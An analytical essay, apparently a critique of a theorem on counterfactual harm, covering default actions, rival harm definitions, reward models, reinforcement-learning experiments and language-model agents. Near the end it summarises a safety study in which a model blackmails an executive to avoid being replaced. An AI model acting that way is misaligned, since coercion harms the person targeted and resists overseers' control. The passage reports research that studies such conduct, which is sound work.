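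This conclusion is plausible, but the judge can reach it without counterfactuals. Bail is a burden on everyone who has to pay it or stay in jail. If the judge counts this burden as more than 1/42 of the value of avoiding a rearrest, release is also the better choice under an ordinary utility. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki note that adding a penalty to an ordinary utility can reverse the choice between the guns. In the roulette case, though, such a penalty would make no sense, because a gun with seven chambers is no more burdensome than one with six. The bail example therefore supports counting the burden of coercion, but not giving extra weight to people whom bail makes worse off.

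Another argument for counterfactual utilities is that they describe how people actually choose. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If we set the utility of getting nothing to 0, the first choice implies that $3,000 is worth more than 80% of the utility of $4,000, and the second implies that it is worth less. A utility function that includes regret about the option not taken can account for both choices. But even if people feel such regret, they might be better off ignoring it when they decide, especially when they decide for someone else.

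Another defence of harm aversion is that it matters who brings about a death. Sarvet and Stensrud observe that withholding a treatment that would kill a patient and giving one that would save her both save a life. Giving more weight to the first treats killing as worse than letting die. Gelman and Mikhaeil add that a principle such as "first, do no harm" might be valuable enough to society to justify some decisions that are individually bad. For example, if patients avoided hospitals that sometimes kill people who would have recovered, more people might die of untreated disease. But those deaths are also outcomes, so a hospital that looks only at outcomes could take them into account.

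The snakebite case favours harm aversion more than Russian roulette does, because switching antidotes kills people who would have been safe. Suppose every patient knows her genes, but the health authority can still stock only one antidote. The 5 in 42 people who survive only with the old antidote could object to switching, but the 6 in 42 who survive only with the new one could object just as strongly to keeping the old one. A harm-averse authority with λ above 0.2 sides with the smaller group only because the old antidote is the default.

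## How the result depends on the baseline and the definition of harm

The default action matters as much for the two treatments as it does for the antidotes. So far, the default has been to leave patients untreated, so treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. But a hospital that already gives everyone treatment 1 could reasonably use treatment 1 as the default instead.

### The same patients with a different default

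In the first model of the treatments, the three possible defaults lead to the following amounts of expected harm:

| Default action | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

When treatment 1 is the default, treatment 2 harms the allergic patients who would have lived on treatment 1. They make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all patients. When treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 harms the patients who die on it and are not allergic to treatment 2. They also make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%.

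The treatments are therefore equally harmful when we compare them with each other, as are any two treatments with the same survival rate. If some patients would live on treatment 1 but die on treatment 2, an equal number must live on treatment 2 but die on treatment 1, or the survival rates would differ. A trial can show that these two groups are the same size, but not whether each is 16% of patients or some other share between 0 and 20%. Treatment 2 is more harmful only if we compare both treatments with a third option, on which patients are much less likely to live than on either treatment.

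An agent with one of the treatments as its default will choose that treatment for any positive λ, because the other is strictly harmful relative to it. The default also affects whether the agent treats patients at all. With treatment 1 as the default, withholding treatment harms the 30% of patients who would have lived only with treatment 1. If the hospital runs out of treatment 1, an agent that measures harm against no treatment will withhold treatment 2 when λ is above 3. An agent that measures harm against treatment 1 will give treatment 2 for any positive λ, because treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.16λ and no treatment scores 0.5 − 0.3λ.

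Using standard care as the default makes an agent reluctant to change it. The improved version of treatment 2 saves 90% of patients and kills the 10% who are allergic to it. If treatment 1 is the default, it harms 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of patients by comparison. A hospital with λ = 3 therefore scores it at 0.9 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.66, below treatment 1's 0.8, and refuses to introduce it. If the improved treatment were already standard care, the same hospital would refuse to go back to treatment 1, which would score 0.8 − 3 × 0.18 = 0.26.

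Under the always-default objective with treatment 1 as the default, the agent treats everyone instead of nobody, but it would keep giving treatment 1 even if treatment 2 saved 99% of patients.

### Where the default comes from

Richens and colleagues accept that harm depends on the default. In their view, a question about harm is incomplete until it names the action to compare with, and they offer no general method for choosing that action. Two of their examples involve a patient who dies without treatment:

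- A doctor fails to give treatment 1, although clinical guidelines require it. The default is treatment 1.
- A passing bystander with no duty of care decides not to treat the patient. The default is no treatment.

The patient died untreated, so she cannot have been robust, but there is a 60% chance that treatment 1 would have saved her. The doctor therefore caused a harm of 0.6, while the bystander caused a harm of 0 because his action was the default. Richens and colleagues say that the bystander failed to benefit the patient, which may also be morally wrong.

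This fits how people usually talk about harm. But both patients went without treatment and died, and the harm differs only because the doctor had a duty to treat and the bystander did not. Calculating harm cannot show whether the bystander had such a duty, because the calculation starts from an answer. One can therefore object that the theory leaves the main ethical decision to whoever chooses the default.

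Richens and colleagues liken the default to the control in a trial, since a treatment's effect also depends on what we compare it with. The analogy helps explain why harm needs a baseline, but the choice of baseline matters more for harm than for treatment effects. Changing the control shifts every treatment's effect by the same amount, so the best treatment stays the best, whereas changing the default can reverse which of two treatments is more harmful.

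Another example from Richens and colleagues shows that duties do not always determine the default. A doctor follows guidelines by giving treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the default were what the guidelines required, the doctor would have done no harm. The researchers instead use no treatment as the default, because the question seems to be about the harm of the treatment itself. This makes sense for a death that has already happened, but an agent's designers have to choose a default before the agent acts, so they cannot rely on the wording of a later question.

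### A rival definition without a default action

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms her if it causes her to fall below this level when an alternative would have been better for her. The amount of harm is the lower of the default utility and her utility under the alternative, minus her actual utility. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest harm is used.

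The default utility for both treatments is set at that of a cured patient. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients, because 20% die on it and four in five of those would have lived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% who die on it.

The remaining difference comes from the 4% of patients who would die whatever the doctor did. On treatment 1 they die of the disease, while on treatment 2 they die of an allergic reaction before the disease can kill them. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets us hold some actual events fixed when we imagine an alternative. If we hold fixed that the disease did not kill a patient on treatment 2 and take away the treatment, she lives, so the treatment caused her death. Under Richens and colleagues' basic definition of harm, the treatment did not harm her, because she would have died without it too.

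Each side thinks the other's definition gives the wrong answer in some cases. Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, which would make no treatment preferable to treatment 2. An agent that only minimises harm would have that preference, but a harm-averse agent with λ below 3 would not. In a companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), they also object that the default action can never count as harmful, even if it is a recommended drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that no action is harmful compared with itself.

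Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition treats failures to benefit someone as harms. If treatment 1 works less well than treatment 2 for some patients, doctors would normally call it less effective for them, not harmful. Richens and colleagues also describe an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, but if the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have done so. If we hold fixed that this other sharpshooter did not fire, the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

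Replacing the default action with a default utility still requires an ethical judgement. Beckers and colleagues say that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in a European country where waiters don't expect them. They give no general recipe for setting the default utility, and regard this flexibility as an advantage.

### Which definitions support the theorem

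The proof of Theorem 4 needs two environments with the same outcome probabilities and two equally good actions, where the more harmful action in one environment is the less harmful action in the other. Whether such environments exist depends on how we define harm. For each of five definitions, the table shows the share of patients harmed in the first model and whether the theorem holds for a patient who cares only about living.

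| An action harms a patient if she dies and | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Does the theorem hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she would have lived untreated | 0% | 0% | 10% | Yes, if the agent cannot choose no treatment |
| she would have lived under some other option | 46% | 16% | 16% | No |
| the action caused her death, as Beckers and colleagues define it | 46% | 16% | 20% | Yes |
| the action gave her a lower chance of living than no treatment | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
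| she was alive before (no further condition) | 50% | 20% | 20% | No |

The second definition is a simplified version of the one that Beckers and colleagues propose, without holding any events fixed. It compares how the same patient would fare under different actions, so one might expect the theorem to hold. To see why it does not, let d be the default utility, u the patient's utility under the chosen action, and B her utility under whichever option is best for her. The harm is then

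min(d, B) − min(d, u).

If u is at least d, both terms equal d and there is no harm. If u is below d, the formula subtracts u from the lower of d and B, as the definition requires.

The average of min(d, B) depends on the joint distribution of potential outcomes, so a trial cannot measure it. But it is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels when we compare two actions. That leaves only the average of min(d, u) for each action, which a trial can measure. The same kind of cancellation occurs with Koch and Imai's additive losses.

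Designers can therefore use the objective

J = U + λ × min(d, U),

which ranks actions in the same way as utility minus λ times this kind of harm. Its expected value is never a strictly harmful objective, whatever the outcome shift. If the patient cares only about living and d is the utility of being alive, maximising J just means maximising survival. A definition can thus depend on the joint distribution of potential outcomes without supporting the theorem. What matters is whether the difference in harm between two actions depends on it.

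### Why the full rival definition brings the theorem back

The impossibility result still holds in the example of the two treatments under the definition of causation used by Beckers and colleagues, although Richens and colleagues say that this definition "precludes" it. In the second model, where the allergy is to treatment 1, the harms are reversed, so treatment 1 harms 20% of patients and treatment 2 harms 16%. The survival rates are the same in both models, so any objective based on survival gives the same scores in both and is strictly harmful in at least one.

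The agent also cannot avoid harm by refusing to treat anyone. On this definition, that harms 46% of patients, because they die untreated when at least one of the treatments would have saved them. Withholding treatment is strictly harmful in both models, since giving either treatment saves more patients and does less harm than withholding it. In this example, the theorem therefore needs no restriction on what the agent may choose.

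An agent that records the cause of death could tell these two models apart, but recording it is not enough in general. Consider a different population:

| Share of patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | dies of the disease | dies of the disease | dies of a reaction |
| 10% | lives | dies of a reaction | lives |
| 10% | dies of the disease | lives | dies of the disease |
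| 30% | dies of the disease | lives | lives |
| 40% | lives | lives | lives |

Each treatment saves 80% of patients, while 10% die of the disease and 10% die of a reaction. Treatment 1 harms only the patients in the second row. Those in the first row die of the disease on treatment 1, and no other option would save them. Treatment 2 harms the patients in the first and third rows, twice as many. Swapping the two treatments in the table also swaps the harms, but a trial would find the same survival rates and causes of death. Any objective based on the trial's results is strictly harmful in one of the two populations.

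### Harm as a worse chance

Theorems 3 and 4 are both false if harm means what Sarvet and Stensrud call interventionist harm, which is how far an action lowers a person's expected utility below that of the default. An agent that maximises the user's expected utility never takes a strictly harmful action in this sense, because any less harmful alternative would have a higher expected utility and the agent would have chosen it instead. The user's own utility function is therefore a safe objective in every environment.

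The definition in the last row of the table is close to the event-based account, under which a person suffers harm when she loses something good, such as her life. Richens and colleagues reject this account because it leaves out who or what caused the loss. An interventional objective can express the event-based account by penalising every death equally.

Richens and colleagues defend no treatment as the default partly by appealing to medical practice. They note that people often describe the harms of medicines as risks, by comparing how often bad outcomes occur in treated patients and in a control group. But this practice supports their choice of default better than it supports their definition of harm, because comparing risks shows no harm from treatment 2, and an agent can do it without counterfactual reasoning.

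Someone can accept all the mathematics in the theorem of Richens and colleagues and still use an interventional objective if they think that doctors harm patients only by giving them worse chances, or if they compare each patient's outcome with the best that patient could have had. The theorem assumes that one of two equally good treatments can do more harm than the other, and that outcome probabilities do not determine which, because the answer depends on what would have happened to the same patients otherwise.

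## What the result says about trained AI agents

Even if we accept the definition of harm that Richens and colleagues use, their conclusion about AI is narrower than it sounds. They write that standard machine learning algorithms are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes in the environment, "even if they are allowed to re-train".

### What the guarantee covers

Theorem 4 is about an agent that has already found an optimal policy for its objective J. It also makes five assumptions that matter when we apply it to machine learning:

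- J is fixed. After a shift, the agent can learn the new outcome probabilities, but nobody changes the function that scores them.
- There is a known default action, and the agent has to do something else.
- The agent makes a single decision.
- Nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome.
- Whoever applies the theorem may pick the shift that defeats J.

The result covers only single decisions without hidden common causes, but J's failure there means it is not safe in general, because a task with one decision is a special case of a task with many. Hidden common causes would make the problem worse by distorting the survival rates the agent learns.

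The need for a default is a more serious limitation. The theorem does not apply until someone chooses one, and it is far from clear what the default should be for an assistant that answers questions, writes code and books flights.

The most important caveat is that the theorem lets us pick the shift. It shows that no J is safe in every environment, but not how often an agent will meet an environment where its J is unsafe. Suppose that after a shift the allergy affects treatment 1 with probability r and treatment 2 otherwise, and that the agent always gives treatment 1. It then harms 10% × r of patients on average. The theorem is consistent with r being one half, which means harm to 5% of patients, and with r being 1%, which means harm to one patient in a thousand.

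The result also does not establish how large the harm is. The proof moves a small amount of probability φ between groups of patients, and any nonzero φ is enough. The agent's choice might therefore harm only one more patient in a million than the alternative would. At the other extreme, if the survival rate is 50% both with and without treatment, one treatment could harm up to half of all patients while another with the same survival rate harms nobody.

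Richens and colleagues give one concrete example of a dangerous shift, the invented change to the aripiprazole model. As written, that change does not make the variance-averse agent strictly harmful. They report no such shift in any deployed system. In an appendix they describe their result more modestly, as a new failure mode in addition to known ones. They expect that harm-averse agents could still cause harm through misspecified models, unsafe exploration or a lack of robustness.

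### Frozen and renewed feedback

The assumption that J is fixed is easiest to assess in the example of the AI assistant that manages Alice's health and learns from clinicians' feedback. The theorem applies if the assistant's designers turned the clinicians' judgments into a reward model before the shift and nobody has updated the model since. But Richens and colleagues describe the clinicians as "in-the-loop", which suggests that they keep judging what the assistant does. If so, whether the assistant becomes harmful depends on what the clinicians know.

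Take the earlier J, which is 1 if the patient lives, 0 if she dies after treatment 1 and −0.5 if she dies after treatment 2. Now suppose the allergy moves from treatment 2 to treatment 1 while the survival rates stay at 80%. The retrained assistant's choice depends on who scores the deaths:

| Source of the scores after the shift | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | The assistant gives | Patients harmed |
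|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.8 | 0.7 | Treatment 1 | 10% |
| Clinicians who see only survival rates | 0.8 | 0.7 | Treatment 1 | 10% |
| Clinicians who know the allergy has moved | 0.7 | 0.8 | Treatment 2 | 0% |

The clinicians in the last row use their knowledge of how the treatments work to judge which patients would have lived untreated. The reward they give changes when the causal model changes, even though the survival rates are the same. The clinicians and the assistant together therefore have a counterfactual objective, although the assistant only maximises the reward it receives. Theorem 4 does not cover this case.

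While the survival rates are equal, the assistant makes the harmless choice as long as it is penalized more for deaths after treatment 1 than for deaths after treatment 2, so the clinicians do not have to estimate the harm exactly. But most of the ratings must come from clinicians who know about the shift. Suppose that a share k of the ratings do, and that a reward model averages all of them. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 − 0.1k and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 × (1 − k), so the assistant switches to treatment 2 only if k is above one half. The same is true if the reward model learns from a mixture of ratings from before and after the shift.

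Somebody also has to notice that the reward model is out of date. Richens and colleagues write that agents should at least be able to retrain in a new environment without anyone adjusting their objectives. Their theorem is a good reason for designers not to rely on this. A hospital that monitored only survival rates would see nothing unusual after the allergy moved, and so would have no reason to ask its clinicians for new ratings.

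### What an agent knows and what it is rewarded for

Theorem 4 is about an agent's objective, not its abilities, although the abstract of *Counterfactual harm* attributes the failure to algorithms that cannot reason about counterfactuals. Suppose an agent fully knows the first model of the treatments and receives a reward of 1 for each survivor. It could correctly tell a doctor that treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have lived untreated. It would still score both treatments at 0.8 and have no reason to prefer treatment 1.

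Teaching an agent to reason about counterfactuals does not make it harm-averse. A harm penalty is not enough either if the agent lacks a good causal model to calculate harm.

It is also hard to tell from an agent's behaviour what it believes about harm. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent with correct beliefs about the effects of every decision. They conclude that an observer who also knows these effects can only infer a range for the harm the agent expects to cause.

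The published range for expected harm is wrong. For a treatment with a survival rate of 80% and a default with 50%, the formula puts the expected harm between 0.3 and 0.5, but treatment 1 in the first model has a harm of 0. The formula gives limits on the share of patients who would live under both the treatment and the default. The correct limits on expected harm are 0 and 0.2. An agent that predicts every survival rate perfectly may therefore believe that a treatment harms nobody, or that it causes every death among the patients who take it.

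### What a robust agent has to learn

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that learns what has changed in its environment and must adapt without retraining. The paper proves that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment if it makes near-optimal decisions after a large enough range of changes. Better decisions require a more accurate model. This result seems to support the hope that capable agents will acquire the necessary causal knowledge without anyone designing them to.

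The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns a reward for correctly guessing whether a patient has an allergy, and 20% of patients have one, so its best guess is no. Now suppose an intervention makes the patient allergic with probability q. The chance of an allergy rises to q + 0.2 × (1 − q), which reaches one half when q = 0.375. If the agent switches its guess at exactly this point, an observer can infer that it put the original rate at 20%. Richens and Everitt use many such switches to reconstruct how all the variables that affect the agent's utility depend on one another.

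They reconstruct a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph of causes and effects together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The network determines the result of every intervention. Unlike a structural causal model, it has no functions or noise terms, so it doesn't determine what would have happened to the same person otherwise. In the treatment example, the simplest network has one arrow from treatment to survival and the survival rates 50%, 80% and 80%. Both models of the treatments have this network, so an agent that has learned it cannot calculate the harm from it.

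The proof also covers only tasks where the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as classification. Harm is easy to calculate in these tasks. For example, an agent's guess about whether a patient has an allergy does not change whether the patient has it, so we can directly compare the utilities of a right and a wrong guess.

We could force the treatments into this form by treating robustness, resistance and allergy as the environment and letting the utility function specify who lives under each treatment. Except in finely tuned cases, an agent that adapted to all changes in these factors would have to learn how often they occur together, and it could then calculate the harm. But Richens and Everitt assume the utility function is known, and here it would contain the facts about individual patients that a trial cannot reveal.

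Richens and Everitt list harm among the concepts that a capable agent's causal model could support. They expect their theorems to extend to tasks where the agent's decision affects the environment, but such an extension would still show only that the agent has learned a causal Bayesian network. To support judgments about harm, the network would have to include enough facts about each patient to determine how that patient responds to each treatment.

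*General agents contain world models* (2025) concerns a related kind of knowledge, the probability that an action will take the environment from one state to another. It shows that an agent that looks only at immediate results can act optimally without learning these probabilities. Even an agent that knew all of them might not know how much harm it causes, because they are interventional probabilities.

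### Harm over several decisions

A health assistant makes many decisions about the same patient, and each affects the options she has later. Reinforcement learning usually handles this with a Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Richens and colleagues add a harm penalty to it:

Q(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × [R(a, s, s′) − λ × h(a, s, s′) + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(a′, s′)].

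Here s is the patient's current state, s′ is her next state, R is the immediate reward and π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the agent then chooses action a′. The first sum runs over the possible next states and the second over the possible next actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The harm is

h(a, s, s′) = Σ P(S* = s* | a, s, s′) × max{0, R(ā(s), s, s*) − R(a, s, s′)},

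where ā(s) is the default treatment for a patient in state s, and S* is the state she would have reached with it. With λ = 0, this becomes the ordinary Bellman equation.

This version of harm compares only the immediate rewards of a single step, so it can miss harm that takes time to appear. Suppose a patient's reward is 1 for each year she lives, and a painkiller adds 0.1 in the first year. In 10% of patients, it also destroys the liver without symptoms, and they die before the second year, which they would otherwise have survived. Ignoring discounting, the expected total reward over two years is 1.1 + 0.9 = 2 with the painkiller and 1 + 1 = 2 without it.

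In the first year, the painkiller gives every patient a higher reward than the default, so h is zero. In the second year, the patients with liver failure would die whatever the agent did, so h is zero again. The agent is therefore indifferent to the painkiller at any λ. If we treat the two years as a single outcome, each patient with liver failure loses 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. The expected harm is 0.09, and the agent rejects the painkiller at any positive λ.

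### A rover that brakes by default

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) avoided this problem by comparing outcomes over the whole future instead of a single step. They trained simulated vehicles with a constraint on counterfactual harm, and believed they were the first to use counterfactual reasoning in constrained reinforcement learning.

A common way to make a learned driving policy safe is to raise the penalty for collisions until the vehicle stops having them. If some collisions are unavoidable, for example because the vehicle starts out too fast and too close to a wall, the penalty keeps rising and training becomes unstable. This problem motivated the harm constraint, which counts a collision only to the extent that the default policy would have prevented it or made it less severe. The default policy here was to brake as hard as possible.

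The simulator supplies the noise terms. At each point of a drive, the program returns to the same state and replays the next few steps with the same random disturbances, but with the default policy in control. A neural network estimates what would happen after that. The extra computation added 5% to training time in one environment and 25% in the other.

In the first environment, a rover drove along a U-shaped corridor with unpredictable friction. In the second, a truck parked a trailer. Vaskov and colleagues also tested a constraint that compares the average violations under the learned and default policies. This constraint is interventional, so the experiment shows how much the counterfactual comparison adds. Each constraint limited either the amount of harm or its probability. The researchers tested every policy from 20,000 random starting points.

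| Constraint | Rover causes harm | Rover reaches goal safely | Truck causes harm | Truck parks safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, amount | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Averages, amount | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Counterfactual, probability | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |
| Averages, probability | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
| Better of two earlier methods | 6% | 95% | 18% | 90% |

(The success rates count only starting points from which the default policy would have avoided a collision.)

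A different counterfactual version caused the least harm in each environment. It beat the matching interventional rule by at most three percentage points, and the published tables give no margins of error. For the truck, a simple limit on the probability of a collision led to harm in 16% of cases, and a limit on the probability of harm did slightly worse. Vaskov and colleagues explain that the truck often had to brake at exactly its maximum to cause no harm, which a policy that chooses its actions partly at random rarely does.

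The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a counterfactual constraint with a modest loss in performance. It does not test Theorem 4, since the researchers did not look for a shift that would make the other constraints fail. The experiment also had an obvious default and known noise, two advantages that a hospital lacks.

### A harm penalty for HIV treatment

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) had to work without known noise. Their agent's reward for each step is the patient's outcome minus a penalty times the harm rate. The harm rate is the probability that the patient does worse than she would have under a reference action. The penalty plays the role of λ, but the harm rate does not measure how much worse off the patient is.

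To calculate the harm rate, Li and colleagues assume that a patient's potential outcomes under the two actions follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ (rho). The harm rate is then

Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, and r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action. They acknowledge that data cannot identify ρ, and recommend trying a range of values.

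The choice of ρ can greatly change the estimated harm. De Lara's two models of the dose trial correspond to ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. Relative to dose 4, dose 6 harms nobody if ρ is 1, about 9% of patients if ρ is 0, and 17% if ρ is −1.

Li and colleagues applied their method to a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 months of records and four possible drug combinations, one of which was the reference action. These are their estimates for two values of ρ:

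| Penalty | Outcome, ρ = 0 | Harm rate, ρ = 0 | Outcome, ρ = 1 | Harm rate, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.06 | 26.8% | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% | 5.70 | 13.0% |
| 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% | 5.25 | 11.3% |
| 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% | 5.07 | 7.7% |

The paper describes this as a reduction in harm of about 70% with a comparable outcome when the penalty is above 3. But across all its settings with a penalty of 5 or 7, harm fell by 58% to 76% and the outcome fell substantially, by 13% to 19%. The table also gives the agent without a penalty the same harm rate for every value of ρ, although the formula would normally give different rates. The table is therefore little help in judging how much the measured harm depends on the assumption.

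Once the designers fix ρ, this agent no longer has a counterfactual objective. Its score depends only on the mean and variance of the outcome under each action, which are both interventional quantities. In De Lara's trial, it would give a dose the same score whether the dose harms nobody or 17% of patients. The argument behind Theorem 4 still applies to this agent, even though it penalises a quantity called harm. The argument would stop applying only if someone revised ρ whenever new knowledge about the patients called for it, much as the clinicians revise their ratings.

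### Language-model agents

A brief search found no language-model agents that penalise counterfactual harm. The closest work was *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), which is about what an agent would have done in a different situation. In its example, an agent sees a bear and chooses action 2, which means hiding. If it had met a lion instead, action 2 might have meant facing the lion, so a method that simply carried over the choice of "2" would wrongly predict that a cautious agent would become brave. To measure harm, we would also need to know how the user would have fared if the agent had acted differently.

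Safety tests of language models usually measure something else. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, study situations where a model must either do something harmful or lose a goal it has been given. In one, a model blackmails an executive to avoid being replaced. They inferred the models' preferences from the probabilities of different answers and found that both the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm affected the choice.

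This shows that language models can take the severity of harm into account, but not that they have a counterfactual objective. A model that had learned to avoid blackmail as a type of action would also blackmail people less often, and a fixed penalty on blackmail is an ordinary J.

Such tests commonly report how often a model takes a harmful action. Jaipersaud and Creager point out that a low rate may mean either that the model refused or that its response never resolved the conflict. In either case, we don't know whether the people involved were better off than they would have been without the agent. In a simulated office, evaluators could estimate this by rerunning the scenario with a default action in place of the agent's, as Vaskov and colleagues did with their vehicles. The evaluators would have to keep all other random events the same in both runs, including any simulated coworkers'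 replies.
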